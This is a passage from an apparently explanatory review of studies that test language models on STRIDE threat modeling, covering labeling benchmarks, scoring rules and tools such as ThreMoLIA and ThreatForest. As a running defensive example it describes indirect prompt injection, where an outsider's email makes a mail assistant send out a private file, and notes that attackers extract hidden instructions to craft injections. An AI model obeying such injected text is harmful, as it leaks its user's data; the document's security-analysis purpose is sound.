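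This is encouraging for STRIDE, but the same students were analyzing the same system for a second time, after many more hours of work. A second attempt without STRIDE might also have improved their requirements. Scandariato and colleagues did not claim that the observation would generalize, and called for a full controlled experiment. They also noticed a drawback in some of the new requirements, which were about data stores instead of the information in them, probably because the students had been studying data flow diagrams.

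### Judging threats with a model's help

All these experiments are about finding threats, but when a language model produces the list, the analyst has to decide which threats are real. Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 paper is a registered report on this task, meaning they published the plan before collecting the main data. It includes a pilot with 41 master's students.

Each student read about two routine jobs, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. For each job, the student judged ten threats, five real and five bogus. Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned the students to four groups. One got a data flow diagram, one got help from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one got both and one got neither. The last column below adds the real threats each group accepted to the bogus ones it rejected.

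| Help received | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model recognized more of the real threats but also accepted more of the bogus ones. Without a diagram, these effects nearly canceled out. Students with both the model and a diagram did little better than the 10 correct judgments expected from random guessing. With only about ten students in each group, this result could easily be due to chance.

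Every student who consulted the model accepted its first advice, and only two of the 21 had any hands-on security experience. That fits Shostack's worry about confident output. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current models, so its error rate matters little now. But students could still accept the first answer from a better model, and this would be harder to notice when the answers are usually right.

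Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners recruited online, but they do not appear to have published any results from this. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) completed a related experiment without a language model, reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*. They had 98 students in two countries judge a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Some had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The students considered data flow diagrams more useful, but having one in addition to a sequence diagram did not significantly improve their judgments. Neither experiment tests whether a diagram helps people or models find threats in the first place.

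### What carries over to language models

One argument for structured methods is that people forget whole categories, as the newspaper teams did with login, and get tired and bored. A program can query a model about each of the 214 possible threats to an average newspaper diagram in a separate call, without fatigue affecting the later answers. The students' coverage of 0.36 is therefore a poor forecast of a model's coverage with the same trees. Reminding a model of the six categories may also help less than reminding a person, since the model can already list them.

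A model's main handicap is more likely to be missing context. The students in the original home-monitoring experiment had worked on that system throughout their course, and they could write down assumptions where the documents left gaps. Context still caused mistakes in the newspaper study, where many incorrect threats came from students misreading the stated assumptions about the system, such as those about logging. A model that receives two paragraphs of description has to guess at many more such facts. The tampering cell for the mail assistant's inbox may lead a model to flag the possibility that an outsider's text can reach the assistant unfiltered, but checking this requires the documentation or the code. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) reports that models' threat lists were plausible but lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. Missing context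 could explain that, although weaker security knowledge could too.

Problems that come from the method itself, such as filler and duplicates, seem more likely to carry over to language models. So does the advantage STRIDE gets from a reference list drawn from its own trees. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that reference lists written by experts can also contain omissions and disagreements.

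The 27 teams in the original experiment consisted of different people, so a threat that one team missed might occur to another, whereas 27 runs of one model share the same training and may all miss the same threats. More runs give a more precise estimate of how a scaffold affects that model, but an experimenter has to test several models to learn whether the scaffold helps models in general.

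## Tests of whether models can apply the categories

The easiest way to test a language model on STRIDE is to give it a threat and ask which of the six categories apply. The researcher can check the answer against a reference label in seconds, without judging whether two differently worded threats are the same. Other tests give the model a whole system but still score mainly the labels in its answer. Models have scored above 95 percent on some of these tests, but such scores are weaker evidence that a model can find threats than they seem.

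### Six threats to 5G networks

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) took six threats to 5G mobile networks from their earlier research, along with the STRIDE categories they had assigned to each.

| Threat | Reference categories |
|---|---|
| An attacker impersonates the network function that registers phones | Information disclosure |
| An attacker links a phone's temporary identity to its permanent device number | Tampering, information disclosure |
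| A malicious base station forces weaker security during a handover | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| An attacker eavesdrops on a link inside the radio network | Spoofing, tampering, information disclosure |
| A phone supplies a false identifier for a slice (a virtual network for certain users) | Elevation of privilege |
| An attacker sits between the radio network and the core network | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure |

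The five models tested were Perplexity's Sonar, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the versions available in March 2025. The prompt listed the six STRIDE categories and gave the threat's technical name, but did not describe the threat or the network. The four prompting methods differed in whether they included four solved examples and whether they allowed internet search.

Each answer amounts to six yes-or-no decisions, so there are 36 decisions across the six threats. Average accuracy, the share of decisions that matched the reference, was 63 percent without examples or search and 71 percent with both. The best model averaged 72 percent across the four methods.

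These scores are less impressive than they look because the correct answer is "yes" for only 14 of the 36 decisions. A program that always answered "no" would score 61 percent. A program that chose only "information disclosure" for every threat would get 26 decisions right, which is also 72 percent.

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy also report F1, which combines precision and recall and gives no credit for a correct "no":

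F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of wrong labels and FN the number of missed labels. The "information disclosure" program would get an F1 of 0.50, and a program that always chose all six categories would get 0.56. The models averaged 0.52 with neither examples nor search, and roughly 0.6 with both. So, given only a threat's name, these models reproduced the reference labels little better than a fixed answer would.

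Some of the improvement may also have come from copying. One of the four solved examples described an attack that forces weaker security on a different link, and it had the same three labels as the handover threat in the test. When given the examples but no internet search, all five models labeled the handover threat perfectly.

### Wrong perspective and missed consequences

One of the two main kinds of error that AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy identify is taking the wrong perspective. Every model, under every method, labeled the impersonation threat as spoofing. The reference lists only information disclosure, because from the phone user's side the result is that private information reaches the impostor. Similarly, the models nearly always labeled the false slice identifier as spoofing. 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, classifies it as elevation of privilege, and only Gemini 2.5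 Pro included that label under all four methods.

The first of these is hard to count as a mistake, because the threat's name included the word "impersonation", which is what spoofing means in STRIDE. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only valid one.

People also disagree about labels of this kind. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a language model sorted responses to AI incidents into subcategories. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. Scoring the model against only one person's labels would have counted some of these differences of opinion as errors.

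The other kind of error, which matters more for threat modeling, is missing what AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call second-order threats. The models almost always labeled eavesdropping as information disclosure alone. The reference also includes spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who records unprotected traffic can replay it. The models also mostly missed repudiation for the attacker between the two networks, who can alter a message without anyone being able to prove who changed it. In the mail assistant, the equivalent would be to label a hidden instruction in a message as tampering and miss that it could lead to the disclosure of a private file.

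Even so, the test may exaggerate this weakness. The prompt asked for category names without any explanation, and a model given only a threat's name has little information for working out the consequences.

### The 2026 follow-up

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy thought that fine-tuning models for telecommunications might help. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity, though not in STRIDE. They used the same six threats and compared 52 configurations of eight small models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and were all built on Llama models that Meta released in 2024. The configurations differed in the examples, the formatting of the prompt and whether the model answered once or ten times.

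Small models sometimes gave no usable label, so the researchers multiplied F1 by the share of usable answers. One telecommunications model with 1 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.75 on its usable answers, but only two of its six answers were usable, so its final score was 0.25.

The best configuration, a general-purpose Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and solved examples in the prompt, scored 0.69 and had an accuracy of 72 percent. The specialized models did not consistently do better than the general ones. With examples in the prompt, a cybersecurity version of Llama 3.1 scored higher than the original when the standard chat formatting was used (0.63 to 0.56) but lower without it (0.49 to 0.69).

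This time the prompt included a short description of each threat, and some descriptions contained the answer. For example, the description of eavesdropping mentions information disclosure and adds that replayed traffic can lead to spoofing and tampering, so a model doesn't have to work out these second-order threats. The test therefore partly measured reading comprehension. The models were also so small that their results are a poor guide to what large ones can do.

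### A hundred cloud deployments

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real threat modeling by giving models a system instead of a threat. The team prepared 100 deployments on Amazon's cloud, AWS, ranging from simple web applications to systems spread over several regions. For each one, a security engineer designed the architecture with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a software engineer reviewed it, and two security engineers wrote a reference threat model. The team also deployed the code to check that it worked. The work took more than 2,500 hours of expert time in total.

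The models received the code that sets up each deployment. In some runs they also received the "component relationship context", the code that draws the architecture diagram and so shows how the parts connect. Some prompts included three randomly chosen worked examples. Munshi and colleagues ran each setup three times and left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had helped build the dataset.

The table gives percentage scores for three of the six models, all obtained with the component relationships included. The model versions are from April 2025 (GPT-4.1), May 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and August 2024 (GPT-4o). The OWASP list here is the general Top 10 for web applications, which has no separate entry for prompt injection. CWE is a catalog of software weakness types.

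| Model and examples | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK | CWE | AWS services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 97.4 | 88.1 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4.1, three | 98.7 | 90.0 | 49.9 | 39.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 98.4 | 89.1 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three | 92.9 | 85.1 | 47.4 | 32.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o, none | 66.3 | 41.6 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o, three | 84.2 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 38.0 |

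Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4o a great deal and GPT-4.1 slightly, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's STRIDE score by 5.5 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, fell from 57.6 to 19.6.

Munshi and colleagues describe the framework scores as the proportion of reference threats that the model captured. But they calculate the score separately for each framework and give no rule for deciding when two threats are the same, so GPT-4.1's score of 98.7 percent may not mean that it found 98.7 percent of the experts' threats.

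The score appears to measure whether the labels match, not how many specific threats a model found. GPT-4.1 scores 98.7 for STRIDE but only 49.9 for ATT&CK. The frameworks describe the same deployment and the same threats, so a measure of specific threats found should be about the same for all of them. GPT-4.1 also named only 56.0 percent of the AWS services in the experts' threat models, so it could hardly have described nearly all of their threats, as the STRIDE score would otherwise imply.

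This scoring doesn't penalize extra labels, so a model could get 100 percent on STRIDE by using all six categories every time. On this reading, GPT-4o's score of 66.3 means it left out about a third of the relevant categories in 2024, and a reminder of the six categories could have helped it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out almost none, even without examples, so a reminder could have improved their category coverage very little.

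Munshi and colleagues also compared the wording of each threat model with the experts' version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, came closest in meaning in most setups, though its STRIDE scores were between 80 and 89. This measure compares whole documents, so it can't show which threats were missing.

### Why coarse categories flatter a threat list

Suppose experts have listed 20 threats to the mail assistant, and a model finds only one in each of the six STRIDE categories. Its category coverage is 100 percent, but its threat coverage is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent.

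The model needn't be deliberately filling in the categories for this to happen. Suppose three of the categories contain four threats each, two contain three and one contains two. A model finds a random half of the 20 threats. It misses a category with *n* threats only if all *n* are among the ten it failed to find, and the probability of that is

C(20 − *n*, 10) / C(20, 10),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This comes to 4 percent for a category with four threats, 11 percent for one with three and 24 percent for one with two. On average, the model would miss 0.58 of the six categories and score about 90 percent. If each threat had its own label instead, the same list would score 50 percent.

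ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, so its labels are much closer to individual threats than STRIDE's are. This probably explains part of the drop in GPT-4.1's score. But GPT-4.1 may also have described some threats correctly and labeled them with the wrong technique, so its score of 49.9 doesn't measure threat coverage either.

### Finer labels and newer models

Broad categories also require less evidence than specific ones. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested whether models could recognize an attack from a record of what happened on the computer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, could suggest five answers and consult reference material. For successful attacks, its five answers included the right technique 64.5 percent of the time and the right sub-technique, which is more specific, 60.4 percent of the time. For failed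 attacks, which leave an incomplete record, they included the right technique 68.5 percent of the time but the right sub-technique only 31.1 percent of the time. A short description of a planned system is also incomplete, so a model may choose the right STRIDE category while knowing too little to describe the particular attack.

Newer models apply the finer labels fairly well when they have good evidence. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on reports of how suspicious software behaved in an isolated test environment. The model identified 201 of the 254 techniques in the reference and added 102 that were not in it. Its F1 was 0.72 for techniques and 0.67 for sub-techniques. Some errors were systematic. All three models in the study missed masquerading, in which an attacker disguises something malicious as legitimate, although the reference had this label in 21 reports.

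The way researchers count the labels can matter as much as the model. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), agents wrote rules for detecting attack campaigns. The benchmark's original score was based on ATT&CK identifiers found anywhere in an agent's output, with no penalty for wrong ones, though agents were never asked to include any. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43. The researchers then scored only the techniques the agent had tagged in its final rule, and penalized wrong ones. The same model had an F1 of 0.74 on that measure.

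Both studies start from attacks that have already happened, so their scores are not directly comparable with ACSE-Eval's. The studies still suggest that ACSE-Eval's low ATT&CK scores would be outdated as an estimate of models' knowledge of the catalog.

Labels made for AI systems can be just as hard to apply. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) to sort 6,639 public incident reports into 20 candidate categories for OWASP's list. The labels were correct 93 percent of the time for prompt injection, but only 13 percent of the time for weaknesses in the vector stores that applications use to look up related text.

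Many of the errors came from categories that overlap in practice. The label for exposing an application's hidden instructions was right 31 percent of the time, partly because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection. Lambros and Wilson also tried four frontier classifiers, and none beat the original three-model setup on balanced accuracy. A stronger model can't fully fix these errors if an incident belongs in two categories and the scoring accepts only one.

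### The supply-chain study

*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, October 2026) appears to show a large benefit from putting categories in the prompt. The dataset contains 999 real attacks on the supply chain of open-source software, in five categories such as typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package with a name very similar to a popular one. With the categories in its prompt, GPT-4 classified 97.0 percent of the incidents correctly. Mistral 7B scored 65.7 percent on a sample of 200, and Niloy describes it in the results section as working "without taxonomy alignment". Niloy concludes that the prompt, not the size of the model, made the critical difference.

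The comparison can't support that conclusion because the model changed along with the prompt, and GPT-4 was far more capable than Mistral 7B. To separate the two effects, Niloy would also have needed to test GPT-4 without the categories and Mistral with them. The paper is inconsistent about what Mistral received, since both models had the same prompt according to its methods section. If they did, the prompt can't explain any of the 31-point gap, which most likely came from the difference between the models.

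Niloy writes that the prompt explicitly defined the five categories, but the prompt printed in the paper only names them, so it is also unclear how much structure the prompt contained.

The task may have been easy for a capable model. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, trained on the labeled incidents, scored 82.3 percent, well above Mistral's score. A similar classifier recognized 197 of the 198 attacks that hide code with invisible characters, because the reports of those attacks use distinctive words. Niloy labeled the whole dataset alone, then relabeled 50 incidents three days later and got the same answers. This shows consistency, but not that another expert would agree.

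### From labeling threats to finding them

All the models in these studies now have stronger successors, and some of the older scores would surely be higher today. But even a perfect labeling score wouldn't show whether a model can find threats, because none of these tests required the model to notice a danger in a design. In the Carleton tests, AbdulGhaffar, Matrawy and Pourhanifeh supplied the threat, and in the supply-chain study the model was given a written report of an attack that had already happened.

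In a labeling test on the mail assistant, a model would read a description of the indirect prompt injection and choose the STRIDE categories that apply. Whoever wrote the description would already have done most of the security work. A model given only the diagram would have to work out the attack itself. If it did so but chose a different category from the experts, the difference would matter little to the user.

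Labels matter when software acts on them. If a model finds the injection but labels it only as tampering, a tool that checks for empty categories may flag elevation of privilege as missing, even though the threat is already on the list. Labels also help people choose a response. Niloy notes that a company should respond to typosquatting by having the package removed and to a poisoned build pipeline by changing its secrets, so a wrong label could lead the team to choose the wrong response.

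## Open-ended threat lists scored against experts and known vulnerabilities

Some researchers have set models the harder task of finding the threats themselves. The model gets a description of a system and returns a free-text list of threats, which the researchers compare with a reference list. In most of these studies the reference list comes from security experts, but one study instead used flaws that developers had planted in their applications. The scores depend a good deal on who wrote the reference list and how strictly the researchers matched threats to it. Few of the studies include a model without a scaffold.

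### Tools against novices and experts

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Van Landuyt, Mollaeefar and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on two applications that use biometric authentication, which recognizes users by their face or another bodily feature. The tools produced 56 threat models, which the study compared with four baselines representing the threats that novices and experts find.

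They matched the threats automatically with sentence transformers. These are models that turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. A program can then count a reference threat as found if its similarity to the closest threat on the tool's list is above some threshold. Unlike a human judge, the program applies the same rule to every list. But two texts can be similar without describing the same threat. For example, "A message from an outsider makes the assistant forward a file" and "the assistant forwards a file to an outsider by mistake" share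 most of their words, but only the first describes an attack.

The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. That limits their value to a company that already does threat modeling, because its developers could probably find the novice-level threats themselves.

Van Landuyt and colleagues attribute the differences between tools about equally to the prompting approach and to the reasoning ability of the underlying model. The prompting approaches included giving the model several worked examples, supplying security knowledge in advance and assigning it a role. The finding is mildly encouraging for scaffolds, since it suggests that the contents of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. However, none of these techniques is the same as a list of threat categories, and the relative importance of prompt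 and model could change with each new generation of models.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, the 2025 study that found less depth in models' lists than in experts', used a broader reference of 745 known threats across 24 system descriptions, or about 31 per system. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, as a single agent or as two agents working together. The models listed some plausible threats that were not in the reference. Both workflows used STRIDE, so the study can measure the effect of adding a second agent but not that of STRIDE. Current models are much stronger than these three, so their gap with experts may well be smaller.

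An older study, *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), did compare STRIDE GPT with a plain model, ordinary ChatGPT, on banking systems. Both had precision below 0.6 and recall below 0.30, while a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored above 0.70 on both measures. But the scoring depended partly on naming the right codes from NIST 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. A tool could describe a real threat and a sensible defense and still lose points for giving the wrong code. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how many threats either tool found, or of whether STRIDE GPT's prompt made any difference.

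### Changing the prompt inside STRIDE GPT

Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, used STRIDE GPT throughout and varied its prompt. The test system was SUNDIAL, a web platform that a Portuguese engineering institute uses to manage sustainability data. Batista used the STRIDE categories to write a reference list of 17 threats: two each for spoofing, tampering and repudiation, three for denial of service, and four each for information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

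STRIDE GPT's own prompt told the model to act as a security expert with more than 20 years of experience and to list three or four credible threats per category. Batista compared it with three extended versions:

- **Decomposition:** the model also had to work out the system's external dependencies, entry and exit points, assets and trust boundaries, and then improve and extend its list.
- **Negative examples:** the prompt gave one overly generic threat for each category, such as an attacker compromising an account through social engineering, and told the model to replace any threats like these.
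- **Combined:** the prompt included both additions.

Batista ran each version three times on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and GPT-4.5 Preview. Measures of word overlap with the reference gave very low and unstable scores, so the thesis relies mainly on another model as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the threats in each category from 1 to 5 on five criteria, eight times per criterion, and Batista combined the averages:

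score = 0.3*C* + 0.1*P* + 0.2*T* + 0.2*W* + 0.2*A*

Here *C* is consistency with the reference and *P* is technical plausibility. *T*, *W* and *A* measure whether the list covers the same targets, weaknesses and attacks as the reference. The table shows Batista's scores averaged over the six STRIDE categories.

| Model | STRIDE GPT's own prompt | With decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.83 | 2.65 |
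| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 3.49 | 3.17 |

Human analysts decompose a system before applying STRIDE, but decomposition raised the average for only one of the three models. These differences may be noise, because they are small and some categories varied a lot between runs (the largest standard deviation was 0.81).

Negative examples led to strong scores for all three models on spoofing, where generic threats had been common. They also lowered tampering scores, because the models avoided generic threats but no longer focused on the application. Batista judged the combined prompt the most effective in most categories. No pairing of model and prompt came close to the reference in all six categories.

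The scoring penalized some threats that may have been good. With the original prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's tampering threats were detailed and plausible, but they scored only 2.44 because they differed from the two in the reference, which concerned outdated software and insecure containers. The judge also compared threats one category at a time, so a correct threat listed under a different category counted as missing. Batista found that such mismatches were the main problem with the decomposition prompt. The judge was itself one of the tested models, and Leo and colleagues warn that a model can share blind spots with the model it grades.

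Batista also wrote the description of SUNDIAL that the models received. It included two details that underlie threats on the reference list: the platform keeps login tokens in the browser's local storage, and the tokens stay valid for 15 days. A team that had not already seen the danger might have left these details out, giving the models less information.

All four prompts named the STRIDE categories, and the reference also came from STRIDE. The thesis therefore gives evidence about how to word a STRIDE prompt, but it doesn't test whether the categories help.

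### How closely a threat must match

In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues tested whether a model-based pipeline could reconstruct a hidden threat model for a browser isolation service, which runs web pages away from the user's computer. The pipeline received the service's components, data flows, trust boundaries and assumptions. To derive threats, it draws on a catalog of software weaknesses, OWASP's standard for checking application security, and STRIDE.

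The hidden list contained 11 threats, and the pipeline produced 12. Reviewers judged that these fully covered five of the hidden threats, partly covered six and missed none. Grynets and colleagues report three versions of the coverage score:

- counting only full matches: 5 / 11 = 45 percent;
- giving half credit for partial matches: (5 + 0.5 × 6) / 11 = 73 percent;
- counting partial matches as found: 11 / 11 = 100 percent.

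The same list can score 45 or 100 percent depending on the scoring rule. Two prompts can still be compared fairly within one study if the rule is consistent, but comparing coverage scores across studies makes little sense unless their rules are similar.

Many of the partial matches arose because the pipeline divided threats differently from the hidden list. The hidden list had a single threat for compromise of the control plane, the part of the service that manages the rest. The pipeline listed four separate threats: privilege escalation, manipulation of audit logs, bypassing of time limits and compromise of the login service. Grynets and colleagues note that this finer division might be more useful to the people building the system, even though it matches the hidden list less well. Several of the narrower threats look like STRIDE categories. A scaffold could therefore lower a strict coverage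 score by changing how the model divides threats, even if the model overlooks nothing as a result.

The test covered only one system, and the matching was manual and subjective, as Grynets and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden threat model also came from OWASP's public library, so the underlying model may have been trained on it, or on something similar, even though it was left out of the prompt.

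### Whether the threats are useful

A generated threat can match the reference and still be of little use. In a workshop talk, Verreydt and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the biometric benchmark, argue that a useful threat description is actionable (it identifies the design flaw and proposes a defense), motivated (it explains why the threat matters) and instantiated (it fits the particular system). The earlier example of a photograph that fools facial recognition comes from this talk.

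The better examples concern feature vectors, the numbers a recognition system stores to represent a person's face. ChatGPT warned that malware could steal them and advised encrypting them in a protected part of the device. STRIDE GPT explained that an attacker could use the stolen vectors to train a model to impersonate the user.

They criticize other output for "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". ChatGPT listed an attacker who keeps trying different feature vectors, and it recommended limiting the number of attempts, which is standard advice for almost any login system. STRIDE GPT listed logging all login attempts as a threat, although logging is a defense.

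Precision and coverage do not always reflect these differences. For the mail assistant, the same reference threat could match both "an attacker may use prompt injection" and "a message from an outsider can make the assistant mail out a private file, so the user should approve attachments", but only the second includes a change the developers can make. Verreydt and colleagues do not establish which kind of prompt produces the most useful threats.

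A more direct test is to build software with the help of a threat model and see whether it is more secure. Grynets and colleagues did something close to this in a second experiment. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the server software for a tennis court booking service, and the researchers ran 221 hidden tests on the result. They repeated each condition three times and reported the most common number of failures.

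| Security information given to the model | Failed tests (of 221) | Failures in business logic (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17 |
| OWASP's general security standard | 42 | 15 |
| Security model of this application | 36 | 9 |

The failure counts within a condition never differed by more than two, so the improvement is probably not random variation. Much of it came from rules specific to the service, such as managers controlling only their own courts, which a general standard can't include.

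But the security model contained requirements, implementation rules and tests as well as threats. A developer might have achieved the same improvement by writing careful rules without any threat modeling. Some of the 221 tests also checked whether the software followed its specification, not whether it was secure. Still, this design avoids having to match threats to a reference list, and researchers could use it to compare a STRIDE threat model with one from a plain prompt.

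### ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's tool

Another way to avoid relying on experts' lists is to test tools on systems with known flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. Microsoft's tool applies STRIDE to a data flow diagram with a fixed library of threats and no language model.

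The design paper, *ThreMoLIA*, describes a tool with four parts. The first collects material about the system being analyzed, such as diagrams, requirements and earlier threat models. The second retrieves the relevant documents, the third combines them with the user's request in a prompt, and the fourth checks the quality of the result. The version in the comparison ran on GPT-5 and could draw on STRIDE, LINDDUN, ATT&CK, ATLAS and three OWASP lists, including the one for language-model applications.

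The researchers tested both tools on two applications built to be vulnerable for security training. AzureGoat, a web application on Microsoft's cloud, had 7 known vulnerabilities. VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer-support feature, had 63. Both tools received an architecture diagram and a data flow diagram with descriptions, but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

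| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, basic input | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, basic input | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, some project documents added | 54 of 63 | not run |
| VulnBank, more documents added | 52 of 63 | not run |
| VulnBank, last two outputs merged | 58 of 63 | not run |

ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of 70 vulnerabilities (93 percent), compared with 39 (56 percent) for Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI feature, and Microsoft's tool found none. ThreMoLIA also did better on the 60 conventional vulnerabilities, where its best results total 55, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool. On AzureGoat, for example, Microsoft's tool missed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in another user's browser.

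Both tools use STRIDE, so the large gap between them doesn't measure what STRIDE contributes. Microsoft's tool fills in the details from a fixed library, while the other uses GPT-5 and several more catalogs. Microsoft's tool probably missed the AI vulnerabilities because its library had no entries for them. A person or a language model going through the same six categories could have thought of them.

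Some of the difference also comes from the inputs. ThreMoLIA's best VulnBank score combines two outputs and uses project documents that Microsoft's tool did not receive. With the basic input alone, ThreMoLIA found 11 more VulnBank vulnerabilities than Microsoft's tool. If it again found all ten AI vulnerabilities, it found 36 of the other 53, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. More documents did not always help, since the score fell from 54 to 52 when the researchers added the second batch. Adamov and colleagues connect this to the biometric benchmark's finding that no single prompting strategy is always best.

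Adamov and colleagues did not test GPT-5 without a scaffold, though it might have done well. In an early trial for *ThreMoLIA*, the researchers gave the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo an application description and a vague request for a threat model. Even without retrieval, the model proposed using the OWASP list for language-model applications or MITRE ATLAS, so its training had already covered both.

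The comparison also didn't count false positives. Adamov and colleagues argue that an automatic check had removed threats the model made up. They treated the remaining threats as valid, including those that matched no vulnerability, because there is no upper limit on the number of valid threats. An unmatched threat can be real, but fitting a STRIDE category doesn't make it relevant. If unmatched threats all count as valid, a tool that lists hundreds of vague threats would score well. A single broad entry, such as "an attacker manipulates the support assistant", might count as a match for several of the ten AI vulnerabilities. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can have high coverage and still produce irrelevant threats.

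GPT-5's training data may also include both applications, since they are public. The researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognize, though a model could still recognize an unusual design.

### What each kind of reference list misses

Experts can list any threat they consider serious, even one that the current system already guards against. But they may overlook threats, disagree with each other or describe threats at different levels of detail. Van Landuyt and colleagues use four baselines, so a tool's score depends less on one person's opinion.

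A tool scored against known vulnerabilities gets credit for finding weaknesses that definitely exist in the system. However, a threat model should also cover attacks that the system currently blocks. If the mail assistant already asks for approval before sending attachments, file theft by email may not appear on the list of vulnerabilities. The team still needs to know about that threat, or somebody might remove the approval step to save time.

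Applications made for security training also contain the flaws their developers chose to plant. These are likely to be well-known kinds that appear often in the text language models learn from. Some are coding mistakes that no diagram shows, so a tool can only get credit for them by listing a general threat that happens to apply. The test may therefore reward the kind of generic output that Verreydt and colleagues criticize.

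With either kind of list, a model gets no credit for a valid threat that isn't on it. Researchers could deal with this by having experts judge the unmatched threats and adding the valid ones to the reference. In the earlier mail assistant example, 8 of the model's 12 threats were among the experts' 20. If the experts accept 3 of the other 4, the reference has 23 threats and the model has found 11 of them.

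| | Original reference | Expanded reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model's threat coverage | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 11 / 23 = 0.48 |
| Model's precision | 8 / 12 = 0.67 | 11 / 12 = 0.92 |
| Experts' own threat coverage | 20 / 20 = 1.00 | 20 / 23 = 0.87 |

The experts would have to do this for every list they compare. With four unmatched threats per list, a benchmark of 56 threat models would require 224 extra judgments, although merging duplicates first would reduce the number.

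## Experiments that add or remove the structure

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, leave the rest alone and see how the results change. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an ablation of STRIDE with equal budgets. Batista kept the STRIDE categories in all four prompts, and so did Pourhanifeh and colleagues in their 5G tests. Pourhanifeh's group advises restricting a model to the permitted STRIDE labels, because it may otherwise use security concepts outside the list. That is sensible in a labeling test, but someone looking for threats might want those concepts. The group also found that small changes in spacing or line breaks could alter a model's answers, so a fair test of STRIDE would need several wordings of each prompt.

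The closest published experiment is about attack trees. In July 2026, Leo and colleagues compared ThreatForest, their system for Amazon Web Services, with a single call to the same model.

### How ThreatForest builds a threat model

ThreatForest starts from an application's source code and works in stages:

1. A model scans the repository and summarizes the application, including its services, login methods and data flows.
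2. It writes threat statements to a fixed pattern: who the attacker is, what access they start with, what they do and what harm follows.
3. For each threat, a separate agent draws an attack tree. These agents run in parallel and do not see each other's work.
4. A small text-matching model assigns a technique from MITRE ATT&CK to each step of each tree.
5. The main model writes a mitigation for each technique matched to the threat.
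6. Ordinary code estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each node, and compiles the report.

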